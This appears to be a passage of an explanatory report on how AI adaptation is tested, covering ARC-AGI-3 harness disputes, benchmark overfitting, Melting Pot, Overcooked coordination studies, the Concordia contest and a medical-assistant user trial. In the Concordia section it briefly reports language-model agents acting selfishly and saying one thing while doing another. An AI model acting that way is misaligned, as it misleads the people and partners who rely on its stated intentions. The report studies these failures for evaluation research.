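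Not every model has improved this much. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier tests with fixed puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 8% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at inferring rules from a few examples and still be bad at discovering them by acting, at least when the harness limits how much it can keep in memory.

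Purpose-built systems have also improved. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition scored 12.58% on three hidden environments. It was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried those first, so it was mostly searching. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. Its makers designed it for ARC-AGI-3, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from a general-purpose model.

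### What a handcrafted harness can do

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public environments. It then tested the harnesses on the other public environments, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let a model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. This harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the TR87 environment, but the model scored 0% in BP35 with or without it.

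The success in TR87 shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls, so its near-zero official score understated what it could do with better support. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also concludes that success with a handcrafted harness does not carry over to unseen environments. The example is weak evidence for this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three environments that the researchers had worked with, yet the harness still worked in TR87. BP35 was also much harder for people (two of 14 solved it, compared with six of 12 for TR87), so difficulty may explain some of the contrast.

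Outside developers have since reported near-perfect scores with their own harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three harnesses from July 2026 with reported scores between 99% and 100% on the public set, at costs from $400 to $2,986. Two of them have the model write a program that simulates the game, test it and then use it to plan. The third makes the model check each theory about the rules against the full history of play before making another move. These are sensible ways to investigate any unfamiliar system. But the foundation doesn't verify such scores by default, and the developers could test their designs on the same environments used for scoring.

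NVIDIA (2026) likewise reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the foundation's figure for the semi-private set, which outsiders normally can't use. The 100% probably comes from the public set. If so, the two scores come from different environments, and the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of AVO alone.

### Whether memory is part of the ability

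The provider adapters are harder to judge, because their developers did not make them for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI started the dispute in July, when it examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest history once the total passed 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and its own brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the oldest history instead of dropping it, the score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

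The best argument for letting the model keep its earlier reasoning is that people keep their memories too. The human players could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next, and Firestone's advice to put people and machines under comparable limits would rule out erasing only the model's. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and sells them with it in ordinary products such as ChatGPT. A harness that removes this reasoning therefore tests a system that hardly anyone uses.

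OpenAI also points out that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had completed Pokémon FireRed and a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. These successes make it less likely that the model is generally unable to learn games, though FireRed has many written guides and Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel.

Chollet has accepted much of this. In a reply in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that developers had built for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if they were available to every customer and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but accepted this if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

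On the other side, the technology news site TNW objects in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. Outsiders also can't check the hidden reasoning that an adapter preserves. And because companies' adapters differ, it is hard to tell whether one model learns faster than another or just has better software for remembering. Several news reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although only the 62.7% came from the same kind of harness as GPT-5.6's score.

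Another objection is that coping with limited memory is itself a kind of adaptation. The standard harness lets a model keep notes, and a person who knew they were about to forget everything would write down what they had learned. On this view, the standard harness changes the model's environment, and Astra's fall from 99.9% to 62.7% shows that some of its ability depends on the memory it is used to. That inference is reasonable, but people would probably also lose much of their score if they forgot their thoughts after every move. Nobody has tested people that way, so there is no human drop to compare with Astra's.

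It is also unclear which part of the adapter raises the score. Under the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium upwards, and TNW reports that it still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting leaves no hidden reasoning for the adapter to preserve, most of the gain in that run must have come from something else, perhaps a fuller record of past moves. Testers could find out by switching on the adapter's features one at a time.

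Retained memory seems to belong to the system under test, because it contains no information about these games, works the same way for any long task, and resembles something people have. A harness whose designer studied the public environments can't be counted as part of the system on those grounds, even if its methods look general. The foundation expected companies to build the best general ideas from harness research into their own products, which would gradually make this distinction harder to draw. It now publishes both kinds of result. The adapter score is more informative about whether a system can adjust to a new environment. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, though even equal conditions can suit one company's training better than another's.

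### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. According to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), this figure covers the levels Astra completed in its maximum-effort run with the adapter, and Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. That run scored 98.6%, so counting only completed levels leaves out very little.

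This is strong evidence that Astra did not stumble on solutions by trying everything, since that would take far more moves than people use, and Astra used half as many. OpenAI also should not have had access to the environments. ARC Prize examined Astra's play and found that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the situation. As with the stated rules on ConceptARC, these written rules may not be what produced the moves, but they fit well with such efficient play.

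The result measures how efficiently Astra and people learn only by counting their actions, and people could easily do better on a different measure. The paper describes its decision to reduce time, computation and risk to this single count as "opinionated". Trying a key takes a person about a second, and the testers paid people for solving environments, not for saving moves, so many probably pressed keys to find out things they could have worked out by thinking. Astra could think at length before each move without lowering its score. Its run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 environments, whereas a human attempt cost the foundation less than $20.

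Astra may also have had more practice than the human players, who started with no experience of the format. OpenAI could have trained Astra on the public environments or on large numbers of generated lookalikes, and we can't tell from a score whether it did. The foundation warns that this kind of preparation would raise results without improving anything else. The differences between the public and private sets provide some protection, but all 135 environments share the same grid, the same few controls and the same progression from easy to hard levels. A model could learn from practice to test each key first, look for a goal on the screen and expect later levels to combine earlier lessons. Those habits would save many moves in a private environment, even one with entirely new rules.

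The scores of smaller models are weak evidence against this explanation. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, scored only 2.82%, so any practice that Anthropic's models received was not enough on its own. But Anthropic may have prepared its models differently, and a small model may benefit less from the same practice. A better test would give Astra a new kind of interactive world, with a different display, different controls and no levels, and compare its first attempts with those of people who had also never seen such a world.

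ARC Prize does not regard the near-perfect scores as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the environments are bounded and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful observation can settle a question. In most real settings, a strategy can fail through bad luck or succeed for the wrong reason, and there is no clear signal that the task is complete. Buntz describes a study in which AI agents spent six days as independent researchers. They could review the literature, run experiments and write papers, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments. These agents may have been less capable than Astra, so the comparison is loose, but their difficulties involved judging ambiguous results and responding to criticism, which ARC-AGI-3 does not require.

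## Changing the people and agents a system must deal with

Other people and agents are harder to learn about than a game board. They may change their behaviour in response to what a system does, follow conventions it was never taught, or have different goals. A system can therefore do a task very well with its training partners but fail at the same task, in the same surroundings, with unfamiliar ones. For example, agents that trained together on the cooperative card game Hanabi learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that no person would immediately understand this.

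They also explain why beating people at a game is weak evidence that a program can work with them. In a competitive game, the program plans for its opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only help. In their example, the program expects 3 points and gets 7 when the person blunders. In a cooperative game, it plans for a partner who will pick the best option for both of them. It expects 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible result, if the person picks something else.

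### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, changes only the other agents a system must deal with. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) let researchers train a group of agents in a game for as long as they like. The test uses the same game but fills some of the places with unfamiliar agents, which the testers trained separately and which nobody may use for training.

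The testers set the proportion of tested agents to strangers in advance. In "visitor" tests, the tested agents are a minority and usually have to fit in with the strangers' habits. In "resident" tests, they are the majority, and the test checks whether their own way of cooperating survives a few outsiders. Leibo and colleagues compare the two cases to the situation of a self-driving car maker, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

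The score for each test is:

S = (R − L) / (H − L)

- R is the average reward of the agents under test. The strangers' rewards don't count.
- L is the reward of the worst agent tried in that situation, usually one that acts at random.
- H is the reward of the best agent, usually an "exploiter" that trained directly on the test with those same strangers.

A score of 1 therefore usually means doing as well as an agent fitted to this exact test.

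In one of the games, a stag hunt, eight players collect "stag" or "hare" items and then meet in pairs. Two players who both bring stag do best, but a player who brings stag earns little if the other brings hare. The table shows average rewards for agents trained with a method called OPRE. The selfish version learned from its own rewards, and the prosocial version learned from the rewards of the whole group.

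| | Selfish | Prosocial | Random | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 | – |
| Among seven strangers who mostly play stag | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 65.9 |
| Among seven strangers who mostly play hare | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 54.4 |

The prosocial agents were clearly better in training. But among the hare players they scored about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, barely more than random play, while the selfish agents scored about 0.47. Leibo and colleagues attribute such results to the prosocial agents having learned only to cooperate, which let uncooperative strangers exploit them.

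This fits the last row of the table but not the one above it, where the strangers cooperated but the prosocial agents still earned less than half as much as the selfish ones. Part of the reason may be that the main score doesn't count what the strangers earn. Prosocial agents try to raise everyone's reward, and across the games as a whole, strangers did earn more when playing with them.

In other games, agents did badly because they were selfish. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, and only the prosocial agents learned to do much better than random play. The best behaviour also depends on the other players. If the strangers always clean, an agent under test earns most by eating apples. If they clean only when at least two players are already doing so, the agents under test have to start, so an agent with one fixed habit can't do well in both cases.

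Another kind of test fills every player's place in the game with copies of a single agent. In a game about running chemical reactions, OPRE agents scored 237.9 in training but only 1.5 in this test. They had divided the work among themselves in training, so copies of one specialist could not do all of it.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection from 21 games to more than 50, with over 250 test situations. In several groups of games, including cooking together and capture the flag, the trained agents scored close to random. In one cooking test, an agent that acted at random beat all of them because it stayed out of the way of competent strangers, while the trained agents interfered.

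These were small networks that learned each game from scratch, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that they did not tune them carefully. We therefore can't infer much about current systems from their scores. But the results show that a system can score highly with familiar partners yet fail almost completely with unfamiliar ones, even if nothing else about the task has changed.

### How the company sets the difficulty

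The 2021 cooking results also show that a raw score can mislead. In one kitchen, no group of trained agents earned any reward in training. When one agent from such a group joined three competent agents it had not trained with, it earned 211.7. The random agent earned 198.6 in the same setting, so the competent agents produced nearly all of the reward.

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had described the general problem years earlier. According to *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, the difficulty of a test with other agents in it depends on how intelligent those agents are. To know how hard the test is, we must first measure the agents' intelligence, which takes another test of the same kind.

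The paper discusses a theoretical solution called the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with randomly generated programs, most of them very simple, and lets them interact. Programs that earn little reward are more likely to be replaced, so each generation is harder to deal with than the last. A tester could then say which generation a system can cope with. The paper says the process looks intractable, and its own experiments use simple learning programs instead.

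*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines social intelligence as performance in a range of environments among other agents. It is relative to those agents, so a tester has to specify which ones are present and whether they are allies or rivals. Including other agents isn't enough to make a test social, since a system may be able to ignore them. The paper also distinguishes social intelligence from being sociable, so an agent that is generous but earns little doesn't count as socially intelligent. Melting Pot's main score is based on the same choice. This is defensible for measuring an ability, but someone who has to share a road or an office with the system may care more about the strangers' rewards.

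Melting Pot avoids the circularity by using the scores of the random agent and the exploiter to estimate roughly how little and how much an agent can earn among the strangers. Nobody needs to know how intelligent the strangers are. The method fails when the strangers are too strong. In some competitive games, the exploiter won too rarely to learn anything and did no better than random play, so a score near 1 meant only that an agent was the best of the weak agents tested.

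### Cooking with people

The strangers in Melting Pot are all programs. For a test with people, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen and serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, and serve it on a dish. Both get the same reward. Zero-shot coordination is researchers' term for the ability to do this well with a partner one has never met.

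Some of the agents had trained by playing with copies of themselves, a method called self-play. The team also recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and used half of the recordings to train a program that imitates human play. Another agent learned to cook with this imitator. The team trained a second imitator on the other half and used it as the unfamiliar partner in the tests.

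Self-play agents did very well with their own copies and far worse when paired with the second imitator. They had trouble doing even as well as the first imitator, a plain copy of human play. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they kept going round in one direction, colliding with people until the people gave way.

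An obvious objection is that the partner was at fault. People, and programs that imitate them, are slower and make more mistakes than a trained agent, so any team that includes one should score less. Carroll and colleagues dealt with this by training an agent directly with the test partner, to see how much anyone could achieve with it. The drop in the self-play agent's score then has two parts:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

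- A is the self-play agent's score with a copy of itself.
- B is the score of the agent that trained with the test partner, playing with that partner.
- C is the self-play agent's score with the same partner.

The first bracket is roughly the score lost to the partner's limitations, and the second is the score lost because the self-play agent fails to adjust to the partner. Both were positive in the experiment. The partner's limitations lowered the team's score, but an agent that could work well with that partner scored much higher than the self-play agent did.

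Researchers can't use this control with real people, because no agent can practise with a particular person for millions of steps. They usually test pairs of people instead. If two people play well together, human clumsiness can't fully explain why a person and an agent play badly together.

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three kinds of agent. The agent that had trained with the imitator did better than the self-play agents in three of the kitchen settings and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In some settings, teams of a person and this agent scored significantly higher than pairs of people. (The team had discarded the worst games from its human recordings, which may have made the human pairs look slightly better than they were.)

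Human pairs are a useful control, but they have an advantage that has little to do with skill. Even strangers share many habits that an agent may never have seen, such as how to pass someone in a narrow space. People can also learn to work well with an inflexible partner, which the researchers think is why the self-play agents did less badly with real people than with the imitator. A decent team score may therefore mean that the person did all the adjusting.

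A fuller comparison would also measure how much people's performance drops when they switch from a regular partner to a stranger. Researchers would then subtract that drop from the agent's, as they would for a changed task. The Overcooked studies compare teams with unfamiliar partners, but they don't report this drop for people.

### Is variety enough?

Carroll and colleagues considered whether training with the imitator helped because the imitator behaved erratically and so exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that they underestimated the effect of variety.

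Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained their agent without using any human games. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could develop different habits, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96. These partners no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with partners it had not trained with.

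| Unfamiliar partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Program imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of various designs and skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents acting at random | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Practice with weaker partners accounted for most of the difference. The result in the last row is the least surprising, because the beginner partners used in training also acted more or less at random. In the first row, the agent outperformed one that had trained with an imitator of people, although it had never encountered such an imitator before.

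Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with agents trained by each method and asked them after every two games which partner they preferred. The agent trained with varied partners scored significantly higher than the others, and people liked it best.

This could be context-sensitive competence, or it could be a solution fitted to a much wider range of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case that suggests the second. A kitchen has both onions and tomatoes, and the human player prefers to cook tomato soup. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues ignores this and adds onions, which spoils the order and earns nothing. Its training partners had differed in habits and skill, but all of them were trying to get the highest score, which came from making onion soup, so the agent had learned to adjust to how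 a partner works but not that a partner might want something else.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compares AI agents with an expert human partner. In one kitchen, 25 people played with four kinds of agent, and only one, CoMeDi, beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with the expert. The evidence for this is thin, because p = 0.045 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the study tested four agents, which made it more likely that one would pass by chance.

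### The Concordia contest

Language models bring a great deal of knowledge about people to such tests, so they might be expected to cope better with strangers than agents that know only one game. In late 2024 a contest at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, tried to find out. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the results. Everything in the contest happens in text. Agents write what they want to do, and another language model, the Game Master, decides what happens. There were five settings:

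- In a reality show, contestants talk and then choose whether to cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may turn out to be closed.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side.

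All agents ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the 25 teams supplied only the harness around it. For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score. The final evaluation used 14 new situations in the same five settings, with different places, times and numbers of players, and strangers the teams had not seen. In most of these situations, an agent could do well only by finding ways to cooperate. Some included uncooperative strangers to test whether agents could protect themselves.

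The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Scores varied greatly between situations, and one had an average close to 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower in situations that the organisers had marked in advance as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. This supports the organisers' view of what makes the situations hard, but it doesn't show that the agents lacked those abilities, because people might find the same situations harder too.

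Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted to the practice situations, which is plausible after two months of daily feedback. Teams also watched the leaderboard and copied what seemed to work. But participants complained in a survey that the organisers had changed the underlying model partway through the contest, and that change may explain some of the drop.

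The five best agents and the baseline then played each other. The table shows their Elo ratings, with each agent's rank in brackets. Elo is a rating system from chess that turns wins and losses into a single number.

| Agent | Among the organisers' strangers (of 26) | Among the finalists (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
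| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The leader of the first stage came last in the second, below the baseline, and the winner had been fourth. The first ranking was very uncertain, so this reversal is weak evidence that changing the other participants had a large effect. A lead of 26 points, the gap between first and fifth place, corresponds to winning only about 54% of the time. Cgcal's place in the first stage ranged from second to thirteenth when the organisers combined the results in other ways. The final ranking was more stable. All four methods put the same three agents on top in the same order, although three of the methods put Megamind fourth and the baseline last. Cgcal's designer had told it to look for common ground with the others while keeping its own expected profit in mind, which may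 have been a better strategy among capable agents than among the strangers the organisers supplied.

Common failures included losing track of the goal, acting selfishly, and saying one thing and doing another. A language model wrote many of the descriptions of the agents' behaviour, and some were generous. In one game, a merchant mentioned paying two coins each for some bruised apples, offered them at one and a half, then lowered the price to one and a quarter. The summary praised the merchant's balance of "assertiveness with flexibility". Selling bruised fruit at a loss can be sensible, but the same description could fit a merchant who gave in too easily.

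No people took part, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall was due to the agents. Gemma 2 sometimes produced meaningless output, and even a good negotiator can't do much with a partner that does that. The model was also small even by 2024 standards. The contest is better evidence that results depend on which other agents are involved than of what leading models can do today.

### Members of the public as partners

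For most language models, the unfamiliar partner that matters is an ordinary user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 people. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, named conditions that might be responsible and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some had help from a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

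When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, and did no better than the control group on either measure.

The control group is partial evidence against the objection that the users were to blame. Its members had, on average, the same medical knowledge as the users and interpreted the same situations, and they did at least as well without a model. But the models also received different information in the two tests. A model tested alone was given the whole description, while a model working with a user got only what that person thought to mention, and users often left out important symptoms. Users also didn't always adopt a model's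 correct suggestions.

A good doctor is used to both problems and asks questions until the situation is clear, so it would be reasonable to count some of the missing information against the models. How much is hard to say, because no group in the experiment consulted a doctor or nurse in the same way. Such a group would have provided a human baseline, as human pairs do in Overcooked. We know that the models' medical knowledge did not reach the users, but not how much of it would have reached them through a skilled person. All three models are also several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for the information they need.

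Testing with so many people is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model to play the user. In the medical study, results with simulated patients did not predict the failures with real ones. A simulated patient that has the full description in its prompt and writes clearly is easier to deal with than a worried person who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

In Overcooked, the error was in the opposite direction. Self-play agents did worse with the imitator than with real people, because the imitator couldn't learn to work around them. Simulated users can make a system look better or worse than it is, so we can't correct for them by assuming the error always runs in one direction. Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners more modestly, to choose which agents to test with people, and then ran those tests.

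## Keeping the test unpredictable, and testing on real work

An unfamiliar partner, rule or game can surprise a system's developers only once, because they can then prepare the next version for it. A test of adaptation therefore needs a steady supply of new partners, rules or games, which is expensive and makes results from different years hard to compare.

### Why the developers must be surprised too

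Chollet distinguishes two senses of generalisation. In the system-centric sense, a system generalises if it handles situations it has not encountered before. In the developer-aware sense, the situations must also be new to its developers. This counts the developers as part of the system, so the system gets no credit for anything they knew in advance.

The difference is easiest to see in a program that doesn't learn. Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. The program has never processed a photograph, so even those 1,000 are new to it in the system-centric sense. In the developer-aware sense, only photographs that the engineer hasn't studied are new.

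Developers can also build in the solution to a whole type of problem. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developers are the ones solving the puzzles, because they work out the general form of the solution and write it as code. Examiners assume that people who take an intelligence test haven't practised for it, and they know that nobody can install a finished solution in a person's head, but they can't rely on either when they test a machine.

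A wider range of tasks doesn't help if developers know the list, because they can prepare for every task on it. Chollet makes this objection to SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, and to a popular collection of Atari games.

Chollet recommends that a test of human-like general intelligence should:

- contain no task that the system or its developers know in advance;
- establish what a high score predicts, by measuring how success on the test relates to success on real tasks;
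- give the same result when different researchers test the same system;
- make clear whether it measures local, broad or extreme generalisation;
- prevent developers from buying a high score with unlimited training data, which means avoiding tasks for which anyone can generate new examples at will;
- list all the prior knowledge it assumes, and assume only what people have too;
- suit both people and machines, and require no more practice than a person could manage.

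### Five years of resistance

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, was a first attempt to follow this advice. It had 1,000 grid puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that stayed private. Each puzzle had its own rule and only about three worked examples, so a system had little to learn from in advance. Chollet didn't use a program to generate most of the puzzles, because anyone who reconstructed the program could solve them all.

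Chollet acknowledged that nobody had shown that a high score predicted success at anything else, and that the 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. Public contests were partly a way to find any such shortcuts, since competitors would have a strong incentive to look for them.

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. This approach dominated for the next three years. Ordinary language models did badly, even as they grew larger and improved on most other tests. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters to the examples in each new puzzle before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, were then the first general-purpose models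 to make major progress.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but harder puzzles. A typical one took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the previous version. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24.03% on the 120 private puzzles. Commercial models, which the contest excludes, were already ahead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% with a harness that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

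Keeping the puzzles secret prevented models from memorising the answers, but it could not prevent practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could set up this practice. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks its solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that a secret puzzle would probably resemble one the model had already solved.

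The advice to avoid tasks that anyone can generate at will was sound, but whether a test follows it depends on the technology available. In 2019, only a person could write a good ARC puzzle. A few years later a model could write one too, so the puzzle set lost much of its protection against task-specific optimisation, even though no one had changed or leaked it.

### The colour code

The organisers believe that leading models had this kind of practice on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. Their main published evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles are stored as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. The model's instructions did not mention ARC or colours, but its reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code.

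The digit 6 has no natural link to magenta, so the model was almost certainly trained on some ARC material. Its use of the colour code is much weaker evidence of practice on a massive scale, because the code is public and a model could have learned it from a modest number of puzzles and discussions of them. Knowing the code also doesn't help much with solving a puzzle, since the rules would usually work just as well in other colours. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much this kind of overfitting raised scores.

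Practice on generated puzzles seems to help. The winning entry in 2025 relied heavily on them, though it also used test-time training, so its score doesn't isolate their effect. But some puzzles can be solved without practising on others first. CompressARC, a tiny network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved at least 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it tried.

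CompressARC can solve a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with no earlier training, so a model's success on the test does not prove that it practised on similar puzzles. But CompressARC starts afresh for each puzzle and can do nothing else, so it evidently lacks the general ability that the test was meant to detect, and a modest score does not prove that a model has it.

### Two kinds of overfitting

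*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways preparation can inflate a score. Task-specific overfitting occurs when developers prepare a system for the public games and then test it on those same games. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when they prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on many generated lookalikes or by giving it a harness with strategies for this kind of game.

For example, a harness might include an instruction to press the third key whenever a certain public game shows a blue square. This instruction is task-specific and would be useless in a hidden game. An instruction to start every game by pressing each key once and noting what moved is domain-specific and would help in nearly all the hidden games.

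Secret games drawn from the same source therefore reveal task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting. The held-out murder mysteries had the same limitation.

In response, the foundation restricts its official leaderboard to systems that, as far as it can tell, nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. It compares them to a person who walks into its testing centre for the first time. It can enforce this restriction for harnesses, because it chooses the harness or at least knows which one a company used. It has no comparable control over training, because companies don't let it inspect their training data. The official scores are therefore better protected against a strategy handcrafted into the harness than against training on a million practice games.

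### The 2026 contest

The foundation's contests have different rules from its leaderboard and let teams build systems specifically for the puzzles. Faisal reports that four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85%, the Grand Prize target, on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with the previous year's 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the score came from the hidden part of the test. With 120 puzzles, a score of about 91% has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points, so the result is comfortably above the target.

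These scores are unlikely to come from memorised answers, because the puzzles were secret and the systems ran offline. Domain-specific preparation explains them much better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write programs that transform the grids and test them on the examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3, an agent tries short series of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. One submission in each contest also used a model trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

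This system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, which are separate from the final private results. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. The team made these choices knowing what kind of test was coming, so the scores partly measure the team's skill. But the system had to work out the rule of each hidden puzzle itself, so it did much more than replay stored answers.

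Small systems have improved too. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The winner a year earlier had scored 24% on the private puzzles. The two sets of puzzles may differ in difficulty, but matching that winning score no longer seems to require a large general-purpose model.

In 2019 Chollet speculated that a system that solved ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a few demonstrations, but warned that this might prove as mistaken as the 1970s hope that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. Researchers could now test this by giving the winning systems of 2026 other kinds of task, with a few demonstrations of each and no further engineering, and comparing the results with people's.

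### Ways to keep a test unpredictable

Test designers have four main ways to preserve the surprise.

| Method | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secret items | Outsiders can't inspect the questions for errors | Developers train on lookalikes, or the items leak |
| Fresh items | Authors and human testers have to keep working | The items are new but the kind of task is familiar |
| Private items that differ in kind from the public ones | A lower score may only mean that the private items are harder | A shared format still allows useful practice |
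| Retirement of old tests | The record of progress breaks off | It happens after scores have already lost their meaning |

Test questions are hardest to keep secret when a company owns the system being tested, because testers normally have to send the company the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore reserves its fully private questions for contest entries, which run without an internet connection, so the leading commercial models are never tested on them. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, comes from the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize.

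Supplying a test with new items takes a permanent staff. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a game studio, where a developer often had three or four games in progress at once, and brought in members of the public three days a week to try them (*ARC-AGI-3*). This testing was needed to tell surprising games from badly designed ones. If too few people could finish a game, its developer watched recordings to see where they had got stuck, then revised it.

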